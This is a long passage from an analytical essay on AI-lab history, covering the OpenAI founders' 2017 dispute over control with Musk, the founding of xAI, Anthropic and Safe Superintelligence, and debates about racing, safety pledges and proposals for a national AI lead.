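Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* quotes Musk as saying that initial control made sense if he was "providing almost all the money". Investors in start-ups normally reason this way, but Musk's co-founders were asking what would happen if OpenAI's board came to decide the fate of the world, which most start-ups don't expect their boards to do. According to Altman, they asked Musk who would have control after his death, and he said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman was recalling this as Musk's opponent in a lawsuit, although OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives a similar account.

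### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the day before, when they were about to make their final commitment, they had realised they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world. Imagining success had seemed so hubristic that they hadn't seriously considered the consequences.

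They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They concluded that he might well keep his control as AGI came closer, whatever his intentions at the time. Musk had apparently argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. DeepMind's founders faced a similar problem that same year, when they were trying to get away from Google.

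They wrote that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they argued, it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could design one that avoided the possibility.

Sutskever and Brockman's email to Musk makes it much more likely that his 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was about Hassabis having too much power. They were describing Musk's own beliefs to him in private and had no reason to get them wrong. They also said that avoiding an AGI dictatorship was part of OpenAI's goal. But they wrote the email 21 months after OpenAI's launch, while trying to win an argument, so it doesn't prove that anyone founded OpenAI in 2015 for that reason.

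They also did not explain why they feared Hassabis in particular. This puzzled readers of the published emails on LessWrong. One guessed that they were really worried about Google's ownership of DeepMind. Another pointed out that Hassabis was a champion player of Diplomacy, a board game that rewards well-timed betrayal. A third thought that Musk and Altman feared a singleton and wanted many people to have AGI instead.

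Sutskever and Brockman risked more by objecting to one person having absolute control than OpenAI had risked with anything it said about concentration at its launch. In 2015 the founders were recruiting, and promising to spread AI widely helped them. In 2017 they could lose their largest donor, Musk, over the same principle. They admired him and badly wanted to keep him, and even offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would let them work with him. But they did not object to there being a leading lab, only to one person controlling it, and they had been ready to let Musk run it for a few years.

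They also questioned Altman, who wanted to be chief executive. They couldn't understand why the title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Six years later, Sutskever wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and helped remove him for a few days, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. OpenAI's founders had kept Musk from controlling the company but had not settled who would restrain Altman.

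Musk had a less flattering explanation for the email. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the jury Sutskever and Brockman had gone back on an agreement and really wanted to own as much of a for-profit company as possible. He had some grounds for this, since they admitted in the email that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. But they said the money was why they had kept quiet about control, because they had thought their equity was good enough. Brockman's diary also suggests a personal motive. TechCentral's *Greg Brockman's diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026) quotes him calling the moment their only chance to "get out from Elon" and asking whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick.

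Musk replied to the email within nine minutes. He called it the final straw and said he would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. But he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and needed ten days away to think.

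The founders had easily agreed that nobody should control AGI when the person they had in mind was in London. But they could not use that principle to choose among themselves, and each could cite it as a respectable reason to distrust the others. It also nearly produced another lab. In November, Brockman listed the options he and Sutskever preferred, in order: a for-profit company with suitable controls, a well-funded non-profit, and "us quitting and doing our own thing".

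### Musk leaves for Tesla

According to OpenAI, within a few weeks Musk called the failure of the for-profit plan a happy accident, because the company could never have raised enough money. He now argued that OpenAI should merge with Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) reports that Zilis testified that a seat on Tesla's board for Altman was "on the table" at one point late in 2017. The others didn't want to work for Tesla, but they expected Musk to build a competitor there whether or not they joined him.

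On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Within an hour, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

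Karpathy then explained why he thought OpenAI couldn't compete. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, and Google could easily afford it. OpenAI was spending its cash quickly, and might be making things worse by publishing research that Google could copy and scale up. Karpathy thought the best option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build a self-driving car within two or three years, and the profits would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right". He thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, but it "just isn't zero".

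Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He wrote that it shouldn't be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. But he also wanted custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. Neither man suggested that OpenAI should accept Google's lead and try to make Google more careful.

Musk resigned in February. He and OpenAI publicly cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla. After he sued, OpenAI (2024) said he had left because he thought Google needed a relevant competitor and intended to build one himself. Evidence of a struggle over control predates the lawsuit. In March 2023, a year before the suit, Semafor reported that Brockman and others had opposed a takeover by Musk, after speaking to eight people familiar with the events.

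Musk seems to have meant what he said about competing. When he resigned, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI to "keep info flowing". According to California Insider, he told her to stay "close and friendly", but said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google.

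About six weeks after Musk left, Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's charter, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". The draft committed the lab to being at the cutting edge of AI and to avoiding uses of AGI that would unduly concentrate power. But if a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A better-than-even chance of success within two years would typically count as close. This is a careful-leader proposal in which OpenAI accepted in principle that the leader might be someone else, though OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival was safe and close enough to deserve its help.

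### A new lab and a call for a pause

For the next five years, Musk put his AI efforts into Tesla's cars, a humanoid robot and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. After ChatGPT's release, he started a new AI company, soon known as xAI. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* describes a Nevada filing, dated 9 March 2023, that names him as the company's sole director. Later that month, he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months.

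The pause would have stopped OpenAI but barely affected xAI, which had no model to pause. Musk had reportedly bought about 10,000 graphics processors. The timing looks self-serving, but it doesn't prove he signed in bad faith. He had been warning people about AI for years, and someone who expected the other labs to ignore the letter could sign it and still prepare to compete. Altman, whom Musk was publicly attacking at the time, called him a jerk but thought he really cared about what AI would do to humanity.

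That spring, Musk told Isaacson that he needed to focus on making AI safe. "That's why I'm starting an AI company," he said. Isaacson also thought Musk resented being left out of OpenAI after founding and funding it. In April, Musk gave his team three goals, none of which was about preventing a single company from controlling AI. He wanted an AI that could write computer code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's, and eventually an AGI that would reason and pursue truth.

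Musk's plan for safety was to make AI "maximally curious". He argued that such an AI would want to preserve humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. In *What to Know About Elon Musk's New AI Company, xAI* (Henshall, 2023), Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at a British think tank, called this quite naive because researchers can't yet fully understand or predict these models, and nothing in Musk's approach would change that. If Musk was right, though, safety would depend on the character of the most powerful AI and therefore on who trained it, so he was again arguing for a careful leader, with himself as that leader.

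Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote in April 2023 that another major developer would probably increase competitive pressure and lead companies to sacrifice safety. By July he was advising xAI. His warning and his decision to advise the company may both be reasonable, since someone who can't prevent a new lab may still be able to make it safer. Many of the safety researchers who joined OpenAI could have given the same reason for joining.

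Booth (2025) reports in *Elon Musk* that xAI took 122 days in 2024 to turn an abandoned factory in Memphis into what was then the world's largest supercomputer, and soon doubled it to 200,000 graphics processors. OpenAI owned 600 graphics processors when its founders began quarrelling over control.

By the time of the 2026 trial, SpaceX had acquired xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk in 2017 against putting AI hardware inside Tesla because Tesla's duty to its shareholders would conflict with OpenAI's mission, and the same concern applies to SpaceX. Musk testified that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, and agreed that xAI carries that risk too.

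### Whether Musk objected to having a leader

Musk knew of the proposal for a single leader by the time he founded xAI, since he had spent years attacking Hassabis's version of it, but it is less clear that he disagreed with the general idea.

The most favourable explanation is that Musk wanted a counterweight to Google and thought only a rich company with one person in charge could become one in time. This fits what he did in 2017 and 2018 fairly well. It also explains why he encouraged OpenAI to look for billions elsewhere as he left, which he had no reason to do if he cared only about being in charge. But it doesn't explain why he founded xAI. By 2023 OpenAI, with Microsoft's money, had become the competitor to Google that he had thought almost impossible. He might have welcomed this even if he disliked the people running OpenAI, but he complained that it was closed, for-profit and too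 close to Microsoft, and started another for-profit company.

Musk's record suggests that he objected to whoever was ahead in AI. He tried to buy DeepMind, then sought a majority of OpenAI, then proposed moving it into Tesla, and then founded his own lab. Each of these plans would have put him in charge. One LessWrong reader suspected that Musk would have found some reason to build AGI himself even without his quarrel with Larry Page. The reader argued that people like Musk and Altman tend to believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else, so they rarely give serious thought to joining someone else's project. But many company founders want control, and Musk may have behaved much the same way with his rockets and cars.

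The proposal for a single leader may still have contributed indirectly to xAI. Sutskever and Brockman refused Musk control of OpenAI because they feared an AGI dictatorship, the same fear that they and Musk had about Hassabis. If they had accepted his terms, he would have had much less reason to start a rival. In that sense, the argument against concentration contributed more to xAI's founding than the argument for it. Accepting Musk's terms might have resulted in one fewer competitor, but it would also have required trusting him to give up control later.

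Musk would probably have entered the field after ChatGPT anyway, as others did. Reid Hoffman, who had covered OpenAI's salaries when Musk withheld funding in 2017, had co-founded Inflection AI before xAI's launch (Fortune, 2023). With so many competitors already, xAI narrowed the leader's lead less than OpenAI had, though it added another very rich owner who distrusted the rest.

In February 2025, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* that the offer could complicate Altman's plans to turn OpenAI into a for-profit corporation, so Musk may have intended it partly to obstruct those plans. But if the bid had succeeded, the owner of one leading lab would have gained control of another.

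## Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman thought about leaving OpenAI to start their own lab, but stayed. Three years later Dario Amodei, who ran much of OpenAI's research, left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The founders of both spin-offs gave safety as a reason, so people who worried about how others were developing AI had added two competitors to the field.

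### Why Anthropic's founders left

Amodei could have helped to found OpenAI and went to a dinner in Menlo Park with Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, but he wasn't sure about the new lab and took a job at Google Brain. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile that drew on more than two dozen interviews, he spent ten frustrating months there before moving to OpenAI in 2016. He later led GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, and had 50% to 60% of OpenAI's computing power to train it.

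Amodei trained the models, but other people decided when OpenAI released them, how it deployed the technology and what it told the public. He and a close group of colleagues had very different ideas about these decisions, and the two sides came to dislike each other intensely. Jack Clark, one of the group, remembers that they spent half their time trying to change other people's minds and half working. In December 2020, Clark and Amodei left with Amodei's sister Daniela, the researcher Chris Olah and a handful of others.

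Amodei has become blunter about his reasons for leaving. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he described a group who trusted one another and wanted to work together. They believed in making models bigger but also in doing alignment work, because computing power alone wouldn't determine a model's values. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people", and that anyone working for someone dishonest was "just contributing to something bad". He didn't mention Altman directly, as Lichtenberg (2025) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, but Altman ran the company he had left. By then the two companies were also competing for customers, which gave Amodei a commercial reason to question his rivals' sincerity.

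*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, gives an account closer to the second version. Hao writes that Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's executives about how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilisation. They also thought Altman hadn't been open about a deal with Microsoft, and that he told people what they wanted to hear until they agreed with him. In Hao's account, Amodei thought that such behaviour could put humanity's future at risk.

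Some of Amodei's colleagues were just as suspicious of him. Big Technology reports that people inside OpenAI saw his focus on safety as a way to gain control of the company. Some found his long memos about values heavy-handed, and some thought he was too keen on keeping the technology's potential secret and handling it with the government. They were on the other side of a bitter dispute, so their view of his motives deserves some caution. But Musk had met the same suspicion in 2017 for a similar reason: someone who argues that only trustworthy people should run an AI lab usually has particular people in mind.

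*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, complains instead that Amodei's early racing on OpenAI's behalf did much to create the problem that Anthropic is supposed to solve. Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which it trained on 10,000 graphics processors. He argued, in part, that safety researchers needed a model capable enough to discuss human values with. Before leaving, he also helped to publish OpenAI's finding that models improve predictably as they grow, which alerted many academic researchers to the prospect of AGI.

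Mallaby's biography of Hassabis supports part of this complaint. In passages that the essay quotes, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving remembers struggling at OpenAI to make language models follow instructions, until he and his colleagues decided to "just make the language models stronger". Irving then moved to DeepMind and persuaded people there to take language models seriously. Mallaby writes that a race had begun "without DeepMind even realizing it". Irving carried some of the urgency from one lab to the other by changing jobs rather than by founding a company.

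Anthropic's founding also led to a feud with OpenAI. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that Amodei has compared the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to "Hitler vs. Stalin" in internal discussions, and OpenAI to a tobacco company. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, another competitor or more enmity between competitors can make a race more dangerous, and the split added both.

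### A different leader

Anthropic's founders knew the careful-leader proposal well. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, who later married Daniela Amodei, had taken part in the October 2013 discussion in which Yudkowsky explained why MIRI might have to do the job itself. The founders had also worked at OpenAI under a charter that committed it to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first.

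There is little sign that they objected to one lab being ahead. Their reported complaints were about Altman's honesty, OpenAI's attitude to the risks, and its release and sale of models. Amodei advised OpenAI to keep more secrets and work more closely with the government, which would probably have concentrated the technology further. He seems to have accepted that the character of the leading developer matters a great deal and concluded that OpenAI had the wrong leaders.

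According to Big Technology, Anthropic's early mission was to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would put pressure on others to follow, and publish what it learned, except for the core technical details. This plan depended on having rivals to influence. The founders still wanted careful people at the front, as the careful-leader argument proposed, but they didn't ask everyone else to stay out.

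Anthropic's founders could have joined DeepMind instead, which would have strengthened a lab whose founder shared many of their fears and left the field with one fewer competitor. It is unclear whether they considered this. Amodei hadn't enjoyed working for Google, and DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to get away from it, so DeepMind can't have looked safe to people who had just lost an argument about who controls the models.

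Concern about AI risk motivated some of Anthropic's early funding. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, invested a reported $500 million for a 13.56% stake. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, which had made AI risk one of its main causes. Eric Schmidt, who had dismissed such worries as overblown at DeepMind's 2015 ethics meeting, was another early investor. He told Big Technology that he had backed Amodei more than the concept, and had expected the company to be an interesting research lab. Anthropic had fewer than two dozen employees at the time. By July 2025 it had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, whose own AI lab competed with Anthropic.

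Even without Anthropic, other companies would have built large language models, because OpenAI had shown that they worked and Google had invented the type of neural network behind them. But Anthropic started with the team that built GPT-3, which few other newcomers could have done. When that team left, OpenAI lost some of its most experienced people and gained a competitor that knew its methods. Anthropic therefore probably shortened OpenAI's lead more than a start-up founded by outsiders would have.

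The careful-leader argument most clearly influenced the company Anthropic's founders built after they left OpenAI. They might have resigned over Altman's conduct even if they had never heard the argument, but they seem less likely to have designed a company that was supposed to earn its place among the leading labs partly by restraining itself.

### Staying at the frontier to set an example

Anthropic calls its strategy a bet. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News user kouteiheika, the company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to less careful developers. Being at the frontier lets its researchers study the most capable models. It should also give the company some influence, since rivals and governments have more reason to listen to a leading lab. The models cost billions of dollars to develop, so the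 company has to sell them.

Amodei calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. His main example is the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic published in 2023, the first of its kind. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels until it had the right protections in place. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this promise could have forced the company to pause even while its competitors continued. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own safety frameworks, so the example had some effect, although governments were asking for such policies at the same time.

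In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped to work on safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the world might end up less safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as a promise to keep pace with competitors even if that means releasing something unsafe, and to put safety first only when Anthropic is in the lead.

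If Mowshowitz is right, the company now behaves much like the front-runner in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's reasoning is also consistent with Gan's finding that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for every lab. But the old promise set a good example because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. Rivals could reasonably conclude from the revision that labs keep such promises only until the sacrifice becomes too great. And if every lab adopted the new version, none would stop unless it had a comfortable lead, which no lab now has.

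TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported posts by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said more mildly that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers.

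Amodei had distrusted Altman's motives for years by then, and Altman had once wanted "someone other than Google" to build AGI first. Each new lab's founders could point to an earlier lab they considered less responsible. Such a belief may be correct, and Coxon himself thought Anthropic understood the dangers better than OpenAI did. But people at several labs can hold it at the same time, and few of them are well placed to check it.

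*What just happened?* finds a similar weakness in the plan to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic's first paper described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way of tackling alignment directly. *What just happened?* objects that nobody yet had such an assistant, so Anthropic was building a more useful product in order to have something to make safe. The same work led to its chatbot, Claude. Hao similarly reports that several of the techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects. The essay leaves open whether this sped up AI in a way that was harmful overall, but argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't have great power.

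The Hacker News user who quoted Anthropic's bet, kouteiheika, had a simpler objection, which was that the real risk lay in the rich and powerful keeping the technology behind closed doors and monopolising it. The leading lab's good intentions are unlikely to reassure someone with this fear, since they are the lab's reason for restricting access.

### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

Anthropic had built a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back. Even *What just happened?* gives the company credit for this. Anthropic didn't release Claude to the general public as a chatbot until July 2023.

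According to *Book review*, which draws on Mallaby's biography, AI companies were still fairly cautious about releases in 2022. A false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. The rumour was plausible because Anthropic had finished a chatbot but not released it, which from the outside looks much like preparing a launch.

Anthropic was holding back without its main rival knowing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, this is the central problem, because the length of the race depends on how quickly each firm can see that the other has stopped. Anthropic could have announced its restraint, but that would have revealed that a working chatbot existed. OpenAI would also have had to trust the word of people who had recently quit.

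The rumour probably affected when OpenAI launched ChatGPT more than whether it would launch something like it. *What just happened?* reports that one researcher described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT was an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the internet. OpenAI had already built most of the parts, so it might have released a similar product within months. Still, the launch drew many billions of dollars into AI, and a delay of a few months might have helped anyone trying to prepare. Mallaby didn't interview Altman, who ran OpenAI, so his account of why the company hurried may lack Altman's view.

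The essayist, who worked at OpenAI at the time, doesn't remember clearly how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The most likely people to do it were at another lab, where researchers also said they were motivated by alignment and also told themselves that somebody would do it anyway. The essayist calls this a "colossal coordination failure" within the community that was supposed to be most worried.

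OpenAI hurried because Anthropic had a similar product. Nothing in the story suggests it was reacting to a claim that Anthropic alone should lead. A new lab with no opinions about safety could have started the same rumour, although it would probably have released its chatbot first.

### Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic's restraint caused trouble inside OpenAI in 2023, when board member Helen Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude and contrasted this with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Altman was reportedly unhappy about the paper. That November the board, including Sutskever, voted to remove Altman, partly because of a memo Sutskever had written about Altman's honesty. The board then approached Anthropic about a merger. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Sutskever publicly regretted his part, and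 Altman returned within days.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes the dispute as an ideological one in which Sutskever wanted to make the models as safe as possible and prevent development from moving too fast, while Altman wanted a profit-making company. Sutskever's memo from the time, however, is mainly about lying. Both explanations may be true. Sutskever already had doubts about Altman in 2017, when he and Brockman asked whether AGI was really Altman's main motivation. Like Anthropic's founders, he had lost confidence in the person leading the lab, though he hadn't turned against the idea that a lab should lead.

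Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it planned to sell nothing until it had built one. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, explains that SSI planned to advance safety and capability together without chasing frequent product updates or leaderboard rankings, an approach SSI called "scale in peace". For two years it published no research, and its website had little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for a job.

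Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest anyone has come to Hassabis's secluded research centre. Sutskever had helped to found OpenAI as an alternative to DeepMind, and in 2017 he shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. In 2024 he gathered a small team, which had grown to just over 50 people by 2026, to work on superintelligence away from customers and competitors. He didn't ask other labs to join him or stop. SSI removed the pressure to ship products, but another lab could still finish first. If a less careful one does, SSI's caution won't have protected anyone, so the plan still depends on SSI being ahead, or close to it, at the end.

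It also depends on investors who are willing to wait. SSI raised $1 billion within four months and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue or product. In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested several billion dollars more. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that the deal should give SSI ten times as much computing power, and that Nvidia agreed after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research. A month later, Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product.

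In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that SSI might not follow its original plan of going straight to superintelligence. He had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He also argued that labs would soon be unable to rely on adding more data and computing power, and that progress would again depend on new ideas, a view that suits a small lab with less hardware than its rivals. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, one of his investors, said that SSI intended to release its first model that month. The rumours that followed were mostly about a new ability to keep learning after training, and some experts quoted by Globes weren't certain that the company had made its model safer.

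There are respectable reasons for the change. A lab that shows nobody its work until the end gives society no time to prepare, and has no chance to discover its mistakes while they are small. But releasing products brings back the pressures that SSI was designed to avoid. Anthropic had made a similar change. It once hoped to stay below 150 employees, but after Claude's release it was hiring more people in a day than it had employed in its whole first year.

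Sutskever knew about the proposal for a single leader, because he had argued about it with Musk, but there is no sign that he started SSI to stop anyone from controlling AGI alone. The idea of a careful lab shaped SSI's secrecy and its refusal to sell anything. Others might have entered the field anyway. The Economist counted 29 independent research labs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion for a lab with a different aim. Investors were eager to back well-known researchers, whatever they thought about safety. SSI was therefore one more competitor in a field that was already filling up, and for two years it released no product for the others to respond to.

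### Huang's accusation and Amodei's denial

By 2025 Anthropic faced the suspicion that Musk had once directed at DeepMind. In June a reporter asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Huang as saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". According to Huang, Amodei also cited the cost of AI and the threat of mass unemployment as reasons to leave the work to Anthropic. Huang wanted companies to work in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

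Amodei told Kantrowitz that this was "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said that he had never said anything remotely like it and had always wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic pointed out that he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to every AI developer, including Anthropic.

The evidence favours Amodei on the literal question of whether he claimed that only Anthropic should build AI. Huang cited no statement in which Amodei said so, and a company that wanted to be the only developer would have had little reason to seek a race to the top. Huang also had a commercial interest in the dispute, because Amodei had been campaigning for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

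But Huang's version has some basis. Anthropic says it builds dangerous technology because less careful people otherwise will. A listener can easily take this to mean that the others shouldn't build it, particularly when Anthropic also supports rules and export controls that would restrict some of them. An Nvidia spokesperson accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that protect established companies from freely available models. An OpenAI spokesperson also criticized the company, telling Big Technology that AI should empower everyone, not just those who consider it "too risky for anyone but themselves to develop safely".

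The harm that comes from proposing to concentrate AI development may therefore occur even if nobody proposes it. Anthropic received some of the hostility that such a proposal would attract, for a claim that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied making. His denial may not have helped much, because people who already thought he wanted control had no reason to believe him.

Huang's support for openness also had limits. Thirteen months after he complained about dark rooms, Nvidia invested billions of dollars in SSI, a superintelligence company that had published nothing and showed its research to almost nobody. He was evidently willing to partner with a secretive lab, so Anthropic's support for restrictions on Nvidia's sales may have bothered him more than its supposed wish to be the only developer.

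### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short declaration called the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such systems might escape human control or give a few people too much power. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good".

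Some of the facts behind the statement are easy to confirm. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for the share sale listed as a possible competitive advantage a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting about it to investors in private. The filing shows that Anthropic was also telling the public, which strengthens his point.

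The signatories agreed on little else. They included people who want to slow AI development and people who want to speed it up, such as Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the accelerationist movement. The accusation about amassing power was vague enough that the first group could sign because Anthropic hadn't restrained itself, and the second because it wanted to restrain others. The organisers also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York, whereas Nvidia had accused it of wanting too much regulation. Both accusations could be true if Anthropic had been shaping the rules to suit itself, but the statement was too short to establish this.

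Two of the people behind the statement had links to Anthropic's competitor xAI. Igor Babuschkin, who signed it, co-founded the company, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised it. Hendrycks argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments. The point is reasonable whoever makes it. But as Exame observes, the statement is about Anthropic's conduct and includes no test of its models, and it gives no reason to think that any of Anthropic's competitors is safer.

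Anthropic's reputation for caution made it easier to criticize than companies that had promised less, because critics could hold it to its own statements, just as OpenAI's critics had quoted the promises of 2015. People accused Amodei of racing despite his plan that autumn for pacing the whole industry. If a developer that claims to be the careful one falls short, people may start to distrust the idea of a careful developer as well as the company.

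### Whether Anthropic's claims have brought in new labs

Founders of the newer labs have generally given other reasons for starting them. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* describes a wave of companies that hope to exploit research directions they think OpenAI and Anthropic have missed. That reason is scientific and commercial, and would apply even if Anthropic had never mentioned safety. Musk was complaining about OpenAI when he started xAI in 2023. Sutskever had fallen out with OpenAI's chief executive, not Anthropic's. Babuschkin accused Anthropic of seeking power more than three years after he had helped to found a competitor, so the accusation is weak evidence of why he did so.

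There is no well-known case of a founder naming Anthropic's claims as the reason for starting a lab. This is only limited evidence that those claims did not motivate anyone, because most of the 29 labs in The Economist's count have explained themselves only to investors or in launch announcements, and a founder raising money would sooner talk about a promising idea than about resentment of a competitor. The emails showing what OpenAI's founders thought of DeepMind became public only years later, because of a lawsuit. No equivalent has yet become public for the labs of 2024 to 2026.

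Anthropic's critics also had less reason to start a lab than OpenAI's founders had in 2015. DeepMind seemed to have almost no competition then, so anyone who distrusted it could believe a new competitor was urgently needed. Someone who distrusted Anthropic in 2025 could buy from OpenAI, invest in SSI, lobby against export controls or sign a statement, all of which were easier than raising billions of dollars to build another frontier model.

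## Proposals for a national lead and the response of rival states

A government that distrusts the country leading in AI has fewer harmless options than a customer who distrusts Anthropic and can buy from OpenAI. The government can build its own system, steal the leader's, sabotage the leader's data centres or, at the extreme, go to war. In 2024 two writers and a US congressional commission proposed that the United States or its allies reach advanced AI first, and critics soon warned that such plans would provoke China.

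### Three proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a national lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American lead in weapons technology was in the Gulf War, when a US-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thought such a lead would probably let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them.

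Aschenbrenner wanted a coalition of democracies to be about two years ahead. It could then use some of that lead for safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical point. With a lead of only two months, he expected the United States to race through with no margin for caution.

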